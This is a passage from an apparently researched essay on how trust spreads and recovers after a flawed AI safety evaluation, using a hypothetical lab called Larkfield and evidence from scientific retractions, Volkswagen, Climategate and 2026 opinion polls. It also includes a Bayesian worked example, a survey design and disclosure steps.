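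This pattern doesn't fit a worry about shared methods very well. An honest mistake such as a contaminated cell line can spoil results in many laboratories, whereas one person's invented data may spoil only that person's papers. Azoulay and colleagues suspect that stigma explains part of the loss, because scientists fear for their own reputations if they stay in a tainted field. They point out that scientists in industry, who presumably worry less about academic standing, kept citing the related papers almost as before, though they avoided the withdrawn papers as much as academics did. But fraud may also suggest that a line of research was never going to work, and the data can't rule that out. If AI follows the same pattern, people will react too strongly to companies similar to a dishonest one and too weakly to an innocent bug in a grading program that half the industry uses.

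Stigma after misconduct can lead people to neglect useful research. In 2005 the South Korean scientist Woo-Suk Hwang published a claim that he had isolated stem cells from a cloned human embryo, and investigators found fraud within about a year. South Korea cut its investment in stem cell research, and some scientists left the field. In 2007 Harvard researchers showed that some of the Korean team's lesser claims contained useful insights. Joshua Krieger, who co-wrote *Retractions*, told MIT News in *Should scientists handle retractions differently?* that funders and investigators should be more cautious about abandoning a field after misconduct.

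The losses were also uneven within a field. Papers that built directly on the withdrawn one and cited it lost 14.8%. Older papers that the withdrawn one cited gained 6.1%, probably because researchers went back to earlier work they still trusted. Fast-growing fields lost 14.4%, compared with 3.4% elsewhere. AI evaluation is growing fast, so by analogy its losses may be towards the upper end, and people may return to an older benchmark when a rival is discredited.

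### Doubt about people and institutions

An AI company or third-party evaluator is more like an author than a topic, since a new failure can call its past work into question. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) studied 667 withdrawn papers and 45,039 earlier papers by the same 1,737 authors. It excluded anyone with more than one retraction and matched each earlier paper with others that had the same citation history. Although no journal had withdrawn the earlier papers, citations to them fell by an average of 6.9% a year relative to their matches.

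When someone other than the authors had reported the problem, citations to the authors' earlier papers fell by 4.7% in the first two years and by 12.5% after five years or more. Each earlier paper lost much less than the withdrawn one, but an author had about 26 of them on average. Together they lost 2.36 citations a year, nearly as many as the 2.88 that the withdrawn paper lost. By analogy, a company that counts only the damage to the failed test could miss almost half of the total damage.

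Some of those earlier papers were on the same subject as the retracted one, so Lu and colleagues' figures combine doubt about the author with doubt about the topic. *The Career Effects of Scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2015) excludes every earlier paper in the retracted paper's subfield. It compares 376 American medical researchers who had a paper retracted with 759 who had published in the same journals at the same time. Citations to the 376 researchers' earlier work still fell by about 10%, so doubt about an author does spread to their work on other subjects. The fall was 17.6% after misconduct and 8.2% after an honest mistake.

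After a misconduct case, eminent researchers (the most cited quarter) lost almost 20% of their citations, more than their less eminent colleagues did. After honest mistakes, the two groups fared about the same. Some of the groups are small, and the evidence that eminent researchers in misconduct cases did worse than everyone else is statistically weak. There is stronger evidence that they did worse than eminent researchers who had made honest mistakes.

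Readers may have been too harsh, because misconduct made up about the same share of retractions for eminent researchers as for less eminent ones. If misconduct were better evidence of a bad scientist than a mistake is, that share should be smaller for eminent researchers, who are more reliable on average. Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger suggest that readers may overestimate what misconduct reveals, or that famous cases get more publicity. Either explanation would matter to the best-known AI labs and evaluators, which have the most reputation to lose and get the most press attention.

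### Does owning up help?

In Lu and colleagues' most hopeful result, researchers who reported their own errors to the journal saw no detectable loss of citations to their earlier work, and those citations may even have risen at first. The absence of fraud doesn't fully explain this, because in the study by Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, honest mistakes still reduced researchers' citations by 8.2%, though someone other than the researchers may have found many of those mistakes.

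Larkfield may not get the same result, because only 21.9% of retractions were self-reported and the researchers responsible had chosen to come forward. Their errors may have been milder or easier to explain, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge, or their peers may already have thought well of them. The withdrawn papers lost 86.2% of their citations after five years when self-reported and 81.5% when not, so readers seem to have abandoned both kinds of result about equally. That does not show that the errors reflected equally badly on the researchers. A better study would compare how researchers fared after confessing and after being exposed, for errors of the same kind and seriousness.

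### From citations to the public

Citations are a poor guide to what the public thinks because experts make them, often for professional reasons. Azoulay and colleagues mention that an author may leave out a related paper to make new work look more original, and that editors are less likely to object when that paper is close to a retracted one. Some of the missing citations could therefore reflect opportunism rather than a loss of trust.

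Evidence about ordinary buyers comes from the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) estimated that the scandal lowered buyers' valuations of other German carmakers' vehicles by an average of $2,057 and cut those companies' annual sales by 34.6%. German carmakers had long benefited from a shared reputation, and the scandal damaged it. In INSEAD Knowledge, the researchers advise that the longer a company has shared such a reputation, the more it needs a plan for when that reputation is damaged.

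AI companies also share a reputation, especially when they sign the same safety commitments or cite the same evaluators. But the 34.6% figure should not be applied to them. Car buyers who distrust German brands can easily buy another make, and emissions are a feature of the car itself, whereas few people choose a chatbot for its score on a test about viruses. Loss of trust in AI companies may therefore lead to demands for regulation without reducing sales. The fall in car sales also doesn't show that buyers were unfair, since they could reasonably have wondered whether other carmakers had cheated in the same way.

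### Who hears about the correction

Doubt spreads only among people who learn of the failure, and often few do. Memon, Makovi and AlShebli (2023), in *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers*, found that 64% of retracted papers received no attention online. Researchers with a retraction left scientific publishing earlier than similar colleagues, and the gap was larger for retractions that attracted more attention. Those who left around the time of the retraction tended to be less experienced. If AI companies are similar, a public failure may harm a junior tester's career more than that of the executive who set the deadline.

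When a flawed paper becomes popular, its retraction notice rarely gets as much attention. *Media and social media attention to retracted articles according to Altmetric* (Serghiou, Marton and Ioannidis, 2021) compared 3,097 retracted papers with their retraction notices, using a score that combines news coverage and social media posts. Overall, papers and notices scored about the same, mostly because both got so little attention. But among the 168 popular papers, 156 scored higher than their notices. After its retraction, one popular paper about getting schoolchildren to eat healthier food received 743 uncritical tweets, 742 of which repeated the same sentence about stickers persuading children to pick fruit over cookies.

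Part of the problem is that retractions tend to come after people have stopped discussing the paper. Peng, Romero and Horvát (2022), in *Dynamics of cross-platform attention to retracted papers*, tracked online mentions of 3,851 retracted papers and 19,255 similar papers that had not been retracted. The retracted papers got more attention than the others in the months after publication, including in the news, but 93.6% of them got no mentions in the last month before retraction. The retraction then set off a new round of discussion, mostly about the retraction itself. So news of a scandal may reach people who never saw the original claim, and it will miss many who believed it.

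Warnings often appear well before a retraction. Northwestern University's *Flawed research not retracted fast enough to prevent spread of misinformation* (2022) reports that, before retraction, the average share of tweets that were critical was more than twice as high for papers later retracted as for other papers. An AI company could look for its own errors by reading critics' posts in the week after a launch. After a retraction, people keep posting about the paper, but readers seem less likely to like those posts. In *Online Engagement with Retracted Articles* (2022), tweets sent after the retraction made up 30.6% of all tweets about the retracted papers and drew 31.4% of the likes. For comparable papers over the same period, the shares were 27.0% of tweets and 38.0% of likes.

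*Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) reports that highly cited papers lose more of their citations after retraction, which fits the idea that news of a retraction spreads better among experts when the finding is already well known. A formal notice also seems to matter. *Self-correction in science* reports that retraction cuts a paper's citations to less than half, while a failed replication has a much weaker effect, if any. System cards have no journal to retract them, so a discredited AI score that the company doesn't mark is in much the same position as a finding that failed to replicate, and people may go on quoting it for years.

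### A worked example

Losing some confidence in an uninvolved lab can be perfectly reasonable. The following calculation shows why, using invented numbers.

Suppose people are unsure whether the AI industry's norms are strict or lax, and put the probability of strict norms at 0.75. Strict norms make 90% of labs careful, and lax norms make 50% careful. Before any news, the probability that a given lab is careful is

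0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.80

In any one year, the probability that someone exposes a flattering error is 0.05 for a careful lab and 0.30 for a careless one. For a lab that might be either, it is 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.10. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the probability that an exposed lab is careful:

(0.80 × 0.05) / 0.10 = 0.40

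The exposure is also evidence about the industry. Its probability is 0.075 under strict norms and 0.175 under lax ones, so belief in strict norms falls to (0.75 × 0.075) / 0.10 = 0.5625. For a lab that had nothing to do with the error, the probability of being careful becomes

0.5625 × 0.90 + 0.4375 × 0.50 = 0.725

A self-report raises belief that a lab is careful if careful labs are more likely to make one. Suppose a careful lab finds and discloses its own error with probability 0.20, and a careless lab does so with probability 0.05. If belief that the lab is careful starts at 0.80, it rises to 0.16 / 0.17, or about 0.94, after a self-report.

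| What people have learned | Norms are strict | The lab in the news is careful | An uninvolved lab is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Someone exposed an error at one lab | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.725 |
| Someone exposed errors at two labs | 0.36 | 0.31 each | 0.64 |
| One lab reported its own error | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

All the spillover in this example comes from uncertainty about norms. If people already knew how careful the industry was, they would learn nothing about one lab from an error at another. Good independent evidence about ordinary practice, gathered before a scandal, would therefore protect the uninvolved labs. The drop to 0.725 is modest, but a regulator that accepts results only from labs it considers at least 75% likely to be careful would now reject those of a lab that had done nothing wrong.

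Trust recovers slowly because a year in which nobody exposes an error is only mild evidence that a lab is careful. Such a year raises belief in the lab from 0.80 to about 0.84. After an exposed error has cut belief to 0.40, the lab needs six such years to get back to 0.80.

Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger use the same kind of reasoning to explain why eminence matters more after misconduct. In their model, a retraction lowers a scientist's reputation by

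p(1 − p)(α − 1) / (p + (1 − p)α)

where p is the earlier belief that the scientist is reliable, and α is how many times more often unreliable scientists have retractions than reliable ones. In the example α is 0.30 / 0.05 = 6, and with p at 0.80 the formula gives the same fall of 0.40. A lab that people considered 95% likely to be careful would fall by only 0.19, since they would put most of the blame on bad luck, while a lab at 50% would fall by 0.36. If α were 25, as it might be for proven dishonesty, bad luck would no longer be a convincing excuse. The admired lab would fall by 0.52 and the other by 0.46.

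The example leaves out a good deal:

- **Shared tools.** Labs are connected only by norms. If an uninvolved lab uses the same faulty program, its score may be wrong even though its staff are careful.
- **Reform.** A lab is either careful or careless for good, so nothing it does after the exposure can make it better.
- **Strategy.** Once labs see that self-reports improve their reputation, careless ones may start confessing to trivial faults. If they self-reported as often as careful labs, a self-report would leave belief at 0.80. Lu and colleagues found no lasting gain from self-reports, so a rise to 0.94 is probably too generous.
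- **Attention and knowledge.** Everyone in the example hears the news and can tell the labs apart. Someone who thinks of "AI companies" as a single body might lower their opinion of every lab as far as that of the guilty one.
- **Scrutiny.** A famous lab has more people looking for its errors, so an exposure there says less about its carefulness than one at a lab nobody watches.

### Listing the claims that depend on a failed part

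General estimates of spillover won't tell Larkfield which of its own claims to withdraw. For that it needs a list of everything that rests on the failed part, whether that is a test, an evaluator or a scoring tool. The hard part is finding claims that depend on it indirectly. van der Vet and Nijveen (2016), in *Propagation of errors in citation networks*, faced a similar problem when they traced the whole citation network of a paper that *Nature* later retracted, including papers that cited it only through other papers. The same approach works for AI claims:

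1. **Define the failed part narrowly.** "Version 2 of the grading program, on answers longer than 150 words" is something people can search for. "Larkfield's testing" is too broad and will condemn sound results.
2. **Find every direct use.** Search system cards, evaluators' reports, leaderboards and internal records for results that used the part, and note the version and date. If an evaluator has failed, list all its results and then separate them by the staff and procedures involved.
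3. **Follow each result to the claims built on it.** These include risk judgements, release decisions, comparisons with later models and official reports that quote the score. METR's risk assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.
4. **Delete the result and see what is left.** A claim falls if it needed the result. It is weaker, but may survive, if other evidence supports it. That evidence must be independent, since three reports that all quote one score amount to a single piece of evidence.
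5. **Recheck the most dangerous claims first.** An error that may have hidden a harmful skill in a model already on sale is more urgent than one that cost a model a place on a leaderboard.

Applied to Larkfield, with some invented details added, the list might begin like this:

| Claim | Link to the grading program | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The new model scores 21% on the virus questions | The program marked the answers | Falls; the corrected score is 58% |
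| The new model needs no extra safeguards | Rests on the 21% alone | Falls; review the release at once |
| Last year's model scored 14% on the same questions | The program marked those answers too | Unknown until regraded |
| A rival's model scores 18% on a chemistry test | Same program, but no answer exceeded 90 words | Stands |
| An evaluator rates the new model "low risk" | Quotes the 21% alongside the evaluator's own interviews with biologists | Weaker; the evaluator should reconsider |
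| The new model refuses 96% of harmful requests | None; people marked the answers | Stands |

Searching only for the faulty program's name would have flagged the rival's chemistry score, which came from the program but still holds, and missed the evaluator's rating, which is now in doubt even though the evaluator never ran the program. Publishing the claims that still hold, with reasons, is worthwhile because readers who see only the withdrawals will have to guess about everything else.

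Outsiders will struggle to make such a list because of the gaps that Reuel and colleagues found in published results. If a report doesn't name the grading program, nobody outside the company can tell whether a bug in it affected the results. Companies and evaluators can avoid much of this problem by recording, with every result, the version of the questions, the grading program, the model and its settings, and who ran the test.

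## Measuring the public's reaction

A list of affected claims shows Larkfield which results no longer hold, but not how many people have stopped believing its tests. The direct way to find out is to ask people. Pollsters did this after one of the best-known scandals in science, and they still disagree about what happened to public trust.

### Climategate

In November 2009 hackers broke into a server at a climate research unit of the University of East Anglia, and more than a thousand emails and other documents appeared online. In one exchange the unit's director, Phil Jones, described a "trick" to "hide the decline" in some tree-ring records. Critics called the emails proof that scientists had manipulated data and suppressed research they disliked. The scientists replied that critics had taken their words out of context, and later inquiries cleared them. The episode, known as Climategate,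 applies to AI only by analogy. It shows how people react to an alleged fault in evidence that turned out to be sound.

*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2012) compared two surveys of American adults drawn from the same online panel. The first had 2,164 respondents in October and November 2008, and the second had 1,001 between 24 December 2009 and 4 January 2010. The share who strongly or somewhat trusted scientists as a source of information about global warming fell by 9 points between the surveys, to 74%.

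In the second survey, only 29% of adults had heard of the emails, and about a quarter had followed the story at least a little. Of that quarter, 53% said the story had lowered their trust in climate scientists, 43% reported no change and 5% trusted them more. Asked separately, 47% said it had made them more certain that global warming was not happening. Those who reported less trust and those who reported more certainty each made up about 12 or 13% of all adults. Among people who had followed the story, 80% of conservatives said they had lost trust, compared with 9% of liberals. An individualistic outlook, which tends to go with opposition to government action on the climate, predicted loss of trust even better than conservative politics did.

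Jon Krosnick, who ran a series of surveys at Stanford University, thought the effect was minimal. *Majority of Americans continue to believe that global warming is real* (Shwartz, 2010) reports that 70% of the 1,055 adults he surveyed on 17–29 November 2009 trusted scientists, compared with 68% the year before. *Large majority of Americans still believe in global warming, Stanford poll finds* (2010) reports that the figure was 71% in a further survey of 1,000 adults in June 2010. Only 9% knew about the emails and thought they showed that climate scientists should not be trusted.

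The two sides are fairly close on the direct effect of the emails. One estimates that about 13% of adults lost some trust in scientists, and the other that 9% reached the harsher conclusion that nobody should trust them. They mainly disagree about whether total trust fell by 9 points or didn't fall at all.

### Why the surveys disagreed

Some of the disagreement comes from timing. The emails leaked while Krosnick's November survey was under way, and Leiserowitz and colleagues say that the story took some weeks to reach the mainstream news. Many of Krosnick's respondents can't have heard of it, so the 70% is closer to a measure of trust before the scandal than after it. The June 2010 survey is a fairer test, but it came seven months later and would have missed any drop from which trust had already recovered. There may have been such a drop. Leiserowitz and colleagues mention in a note that,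 on an identical question, trust fell by 11 points between Krosnick's November survey and a Washington Post–ABC News poll two weeks later. With about 1,000 people in each poll, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 4 or 5 points. But different organisations ran the two polls, and differences in how they found and weighted respondents could account for some of the drop.

The surveys also used different cutoffs between trust and distrust. Krosnick offered five answers and counted "completely", "a lot" and "a moderate amount" as trust. Legal Planet's *attitudes toward climate change and environmental science* (2012), a blog post about a later survey with the same wording, reports that roughly a third of the public had a lot of trust, a third had a moderate amount, and a third had little or none. The share of Americans who trust scientists is therefore two-thirds if the middle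 group is counted as trusting and only one-third if it isn't. Krosnick's total would also have missed a drop from "completely" to "a moderate amount" in someone who had read the emails. Leiserowitz and colleagues offered four answers with no middle, so lukewarm people had to choose a side.

ABC News' *Fewer, Still Most, Back Regulations on Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2009) reported that 56% of 1,003 adults polled on 10–13 December did not trust what scientists say about the environment. Krosnick had put the figure at 30% a few weeks earlier. Few people change their minds that fast, so much of the gap probably comes from how the pollsters asked the question or grouped the answers.

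Estimates of awareness varied just as widely. In Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2009), a survey of 1,000 adults on 1–2 December, 49% said they had followed news of the emails very or somewhat closely. A few weeks later, only 29% told Leiserowitz and colleagues that they had heard of the emails at all. Rasmussen asked how closely people had followed the story without first asking whether they had heard of it, which makes it awkward to admit that they hadn't. *Trust in Scientists*, from Stanford's Political Psychology Research Group, reports that in June 2010 about a third of Americans remembered something about Climategate, but 71% of those people could recall no details, which leaves only about one American in ten who could.

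Rasmussen also asked how likely it was that "some scientists have falsified research data" to support their own theories, and 59% called it likely. The question suggests a motive, and even one dishonest scientist would make the statement true.

Asking people how a story changed them can mislead too. The 53% figure comes from people who had to remember how much they used to trust climate scientists and say what caused any change. A person who had never trusted them could answer "much less" to express disapproval. Many such answers could produce the gap between conservatives and liberals, but so could a real loss of trust among conservatives. Moynihan, Langer and Craighill (2010), in *An End to a Means*, raise a similar doubt about surveys of belief in global warming. They prefer the term "expressed belief", because an answer may reflect a person's politics or opinion of a proposed law as much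 as any view of the facts.

Polls also show that opinion was changing before the emails leaked. In ABC News polls, the share of respondents who said the world was warming fell from 80% in July 2008 to 72% in mid-November 2009, with a drop of 20 points among Republicans and 1 point among Democrats. The Pew Research Center recorded a fall from 71% to 57% between April 2008 and October 2009. Leiserowitz and colleagues found the same fall over a period that included the leak. The questions differed, so the exact match is a coincidence, but the Pew result shows that a drop of that size could happen without the leak.

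Scruggs and Benegal, in *Declining public concern about climate change*, examined more than thirty years of opinion data and concluded that economic insecurity during the recession was the most likely cause of the decline. Evidence from European countries supports their conclusion. A recession explains why people would worry less about the climate, but less clearly why they would trust scientists less. Krosnick blamed a run of cool weather, which seemed to sway only the minority who already distrusted scientists. Leiserowitz and colleagues considered the economy, the weather and shrinking news coverage, and still concluded that Climategate had deepened a decline already under way.

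The evidence best fits a loss of trust among roughly one adult in eight, most of whom were already inclined to doubt climate science. It is still uncertain whether total trust fell for long. Leiserowitz and colleagues' figure for May 2011 was 76%, 7 points below the 2008 level, while the Stanford series was 72% in 2006 and 74% in 2020. Princeton University's *Public interest in climate change unshaken by scandal, but unstirred by science* (2014) describes an analysis of internet searches that found no lasting effect on public interest, but people can stay interested in a subject while trusting its experts less.

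### Trust in AI companies in 2026

Polls about AI companies have the same wording problems. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Americans how much they trust the leaders of AI companies. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), from 13 November, asked about the leaders of "major" AI companies. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) asked about businesses that use AI, which include banks and shops as well as AI developers. Anthropic (2026) paid for a very large survey that asked whom people trust to make decisions about AI. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) asked about the motives behind regulations that AI companies had proposed.

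| Poll | Dates and sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 November–11 December 2025; 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over | Trusting AI companies to make decisions about AI's development and use | 15% trust them |
| Gallup | 2026; US adults | Trusting businesses to use AI responsibly | 27% "a lot" or "some", down from 31% in 2025 |
| Verasight | 18–19 June 2026; 1,690 US adults | Main purpose of the companies' proposed regulations | 43% to benefit the companies, 9% to protect the public |
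| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September 2026; US adults | Trusting the leaders of AI companies | 24% "a lot" or "some", 74% "not so much" or "none" |

All of these polls found low trust, but their results can't be combined into a trend. The 15% from late 2025 and the 24% from September 2026 don't show that trust rose, because they come from different questions. A person may have some trust in a company's leaders and still not want to leave the decisions to them. Anthropic's large sample gives its poll a margin of error of only 0.6 points, but that doesn't make its question a better measure of trust in safety tests.

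British opinion looks similar. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reports that three in five Britons are not fans of the big AI companies. Another YouGov question, *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence* (2026), comes closer to a safety claim. On 25 September, it asked Britons about AI companies' ability to control their models and prevent people from using them to hack confidential data. A question like that could measure the effect of a failed cybersecurity test better than one about leaders in general.

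### Wanting tests and believing them

A large majority of Americans want AI systems to be tested for safety. In Verasight's survey, 89% supported making companies publish safety-test results for their most powerful systems, and the same share supported independent review before release. Quinnipiac found that 86% favoured requiring companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In a Gallup survey, 72% said independent experts should run safety tests, while 48% said the government should and 37% said the companies themselves should (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*).

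None of these questions measured whether people would believe the test results. Someone may want outside tests because they distrust the whole industry, and may still distrust it after the tests find no problems. Respondents could also support a rule without giving up anything else. When respondents to Anthropic's survey had to choose three priorities from a list, 29% picked independent watchdogs with real power, compared with 47% for legal liability for harm and 44% for putting safety ahead of growth.

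Surveys and interviews offer some indirect evidence about whom people would believe. In Anthropic's survey, 43% trusted independent experts to make decisions about AI, a larger share than trusted any other group. Governments are trusted less, at least in the United States. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed, against a global average of 54%. In *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), an interview study about labels that certify AI systems, the most popular idea was to have an unbiased third party issue the labels. But the interviewees also made 20 remarks that were sceptical of AI in general, which a label may do little to address.

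Verasight came closest to asking about a particular verdict. During a dispute between Anthropic and the US government over the safety of a new model, it asked people which of the two they trusted more to determine whether the model was safe. 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic, while 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Most people hadn't followed Climategate closely enough to react to it either.

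### No poll of a failed evaluation

No published poll from 2025 or 2026 can show how the discovery of a particular flawed AI evaluation affected trust. To measure that, pollsters would need to ask the same question before and after the discovery and identify which respondents had heard about it. Quinnipiac's September poll followed widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents, and the share of respondents expecting AI to do more harm than good in their lives had changed little since March. But that question was about AI in general, and people may react differently to warnings about AI than to the discovery of a flawed evaluation.

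Gallup asked its trust question twice, a year apart, but too much happened in between to attribute the four-point fall in trust to any one event. Trust fell most among adults under 30, from 30% to 20%, and over the same period the share of them who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75%. Fear for jobs may be another explanation for the fall, as the recession was for the changes in opinion that surveys found after Climategate.

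The best model for a proper study is *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. It covers two surveys, one of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and one of 1,320 in June and July, with 1,241 people answering both. The share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Opposition to new data centres near people's homes rose from 49% to 61%, so the method can detect a real shift within four months. Neither survey included a question about trust in AI companies.

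No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have shown people a discredited AI safety test and measured the effect on their trust. The nearest evidence is *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels that tell social media users when an image is AI-generated. It found that users' trust in these labels is fragile if the system mislabels images. It also cites earlier research in which people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster who had made the same error. If that holds for safety tests, Larkfield may lose more trust over its automatic grader than it would have over a careless human marker. But hardly anyone can judge a test about viruses for themselves, as people often can with an image label.

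### Designing the missing study

The missing study needs to combine surveys before and after a real event with an experiment. The surveys would measure how the public reacts, including whether people notice the event at all, but they can't easily isolate the cause of a change. An experiment can, but it makes every participant pay attention.

For the survey, researchers would put the same questions to the same people every few months, so that a baseline already exists when something goes wrong. They would question them again within about two weeks of a failure, and once more three months later to see whether any loss lasts. The questions might cover:

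- **Trust in companies.** Ask about AI companies in general and several by name, so that spillover to uninvolved companies is visible. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) offers a ready-made item on whether people trust the creators of large language models to "put safety over profits".
- **Belief in results.** "Suppose independent experts tested a new AI model and reported that it was safe. How likely is it that the model is safe?" Half the sample would see "the company that made it" in place of "independent experts". A second version would have the testers report that the model was dangerous.
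- **Trust in other industries.** If trust in carmakers and drug companies falls by the same amount, the cause is probably not an AI test.
- **Awareness.** After the event, ask people to describe in their own words any recent news about AI testing. This should come last, because it may remind them of the story, and it should come without a list of scandals to agree to.

Researchers can work out whether the news changed people's trust by comparing each person's earlier and later answers, so they should not ask people directly.

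#### How many people to ask

Suppose 40% of people trust AI safety tests before a failure and 35% do afterwards. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size if it is real, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If they question different people each time, the number they need in each wave is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.65) / (0.40 − 0.35)² ≈ 1,470

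The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much individual answers vary, and the last is the square of the fall. Detecting a fall half as large therefore requires roughly four times the sample.

That figure assumes a simple random sample. Pollsters weight responses to match the population, which makes the estimates less precise. Annenberg's summer survey had a "design effect", the measure of this loss of precision, of 1.67. With the same design effect, the study would need 1.67 times as many people, or about 2,450 per wave.

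Questioning the same people twice reduces the number again, because it removes the differences between one sample and the next. On four of Annenberg's questions, the correlation between people's first and second answers ranged from 0.55 to 0.66. A yes-or-no measure would probably be a little less stable, so the table uses 0.5.

| Design | People needed to detect a fall from 40% to 35% |
|---|---|
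| Different people each time, no weighting | 1,470 per wave |
| Different people each time, weighted | 2,450 per wave |
| Same people both times, weighted | 1,230 |
| Same, if 7% drop out as in Annenberg's survey | 1,320 at the start |

Annenberg's panel is already large enough, so adding a few questions to an existing survey could be much cheaper than building a new one.

Low awareness is a bigger obstacle. If a quarter of adults follow the story, as with Climategate, and trust falls by 5 points among them, the fall across the whole population is 1.25 points. Detecting a change that small with a new sample each time would take about 24,000 people per wave, even before weighting. A study of realistic size should instead compare the change in trust between people who heard about the failure and people who didn't. People who follow AI news may differ from everyone else, but earlier answers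 from both groups would at least show whether their trust was already diverging.

#### The experiment

In the experiment, each participant would read a short news story about an invented company much like Larkfield, which had announced that its model was safe. Researchers would randomly vary three facts about the flaw:

| What varies | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of fault | A bug in the grading program | Staff graded the answers twice and published only the reassuring score |
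| Who found it | The company's own staff | An outside researcher |
| Response | A corrected score | A corrected score, every regraded answer and an outside review |

This gives eight stories. Half the participants would see each version of a fact, so about 2,940 people, or 370 per story, would be enough to detect a 5-point effect of any one fact. Another 1,000 or so would read about the company's announcement with no flaw, to show how much the bad news lowers trust overall. Testing whether one fact changes the effect of another would take many more people. For example, a self-report might help after a bug but not after a cover-up, and detecting a 5-point difference of that kind would take about 11,700 people across the eight stories.

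Participants would answer the survey panel's questions about trust, then say whether they think the company acted dishonestly, since people may assume a cover-up even when the story describes a bug. The researchers should then tell everyone that the company was invented, and question them again a month later. The immediate effects will probably be larger than those of a real scandal, since people don't normally have to read the news to the end. An invented company also has no reputation, good or bad, so the experiment is better for ranking faults and responses than for forecasting how far trust in a real company would fall.

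### Political sorting

Opinion on AI testing doesn't yet divide much by party. In Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 91% of Democrats and 87% of Republicans supported independent review. The parties differ more on regulation in general. Annenberg found that 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little.

Agreement between the parties could break down quickly once politicians take sides. Verasight tested a proposal to make AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund, and told a random half of respondents that it came from Senator Bernie Sanders. Republican support was 59% without his name and 48% with it. If a prominent politician took up an AI testing scandal, many people might react to the politician rather than to the test.

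Climategate cast doubt on a warning, and the people who lost trust were mostly those who already disliked the warning. An AI failure can hide a danger, as Larkfield's flaw did, or exaggerate one. The first kind would suit people who already distrust the industry, and the second would suit opponents of regulation. Researchers should therefore run the experiment with both kinds of error. They should also record people's politics and views on AI before any event, because a national average could stay flat while one group lost trust and another gained it.

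### When trust is already low

In Quinnipiac's poll, 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, so their answers can't go any lower. Only 24% had "some" trust or more. If a scandal reduced that share by an eighth, the same proportion as a fall from 40% to 35%, it would drop to 21%. Detecting that drop would take about 3,040 people per wave before weighting. Researchers should keep all four of Quinnipiac's answers separate, so that a move from "not so much" to "none" counts as a loss of trust.

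Trust in AI companies could fall further. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that tobacco and gambling companies are far more unpopular in Britain than AI companies. Independent experts have more trust to lose, since 43% of Americans trust them to make decisions about AI and most want them to run the tests. If a scandal discredits an outside evaluator, a survey covering only AI companies could miss most of the loss of trust.

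## Disclosing the flaw and repairing trust

A good survey takes weeks, but Larkfield has to respond on the day the researcher publishes. Roughly in this order, it has to preserve the evidence, stop relying on the result, tell the people affected, publish what it knows and doesn't know, rerun or withdraw the test, and record the correction wherever the original claim appears.

At each step Larkfield can act quickly or wait until it is sure, and the better choice depends on which mistake would cost more. Let p be the probability that the 21% is wrong, C the cost of a pause that turns out to be unnecessary, and H the harm from carrying on when the score was wrong. Pausing is better when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, or

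p > C / (C + H)

If wrongly carrying on would do 20 times as much harm as a needless pause, Larkfield should pause once it sees a 1 in 21 chance, about 5%, that the researcher is right. If a false explanation would do 20 times as much harm as another week's delay, Larkfield should wait until it is about 95% sure of the cause before naming one.

### The six steps at Larkfield

Preserving the evidence comes first because it takes almost no effort, and Larkfield can do it before it knows whether the researcher is right. Staff should copy the 200 saved answers, the version of the grading program that marked them, the settings, the logs and any messages about the launch, and store the copies where nobody on the testing team can change them. The usual, well-meant mistake is for an engineer to delete the cut-off and rerun the program, which overwrites the old scores, so nobody can then prove how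 the 21% came about. If the company's chat system deletes old messages automatically, the record of who knew about the fault may disappear too.

Larkfield should then stop relying on the score, and the 5% threshold applies to this decision. It can switch on extra safeguards against questions about viruses that afternoon and remove them if the researcher proves to be mistaken. Leaving everything as it is until an investigation ends, as companies may be tempted to do, means trusting the score in the meantime. Suspending every result the company has published, including the refusal rate that people marked by hand, would also be a mistake.

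Next, Larkfield should contact anyone who has acted on the claim or could suffer from it: customers, regulators, the evaluator that quoted the 21% and the rival that uses the same program. A private warning can be short and incomplete, because it only has to let people take precautions. It shouldn't stay private for long, since a leak would make the silence look like a cover-up. A dangerous skill can justify a brief delay before the public announcement. If Larkfield had found the fault itself, it should have put the safeguards in place before announcing a score of 58%, because otherwise it would have advertised an unprotected model to people who wanted to misuse it.

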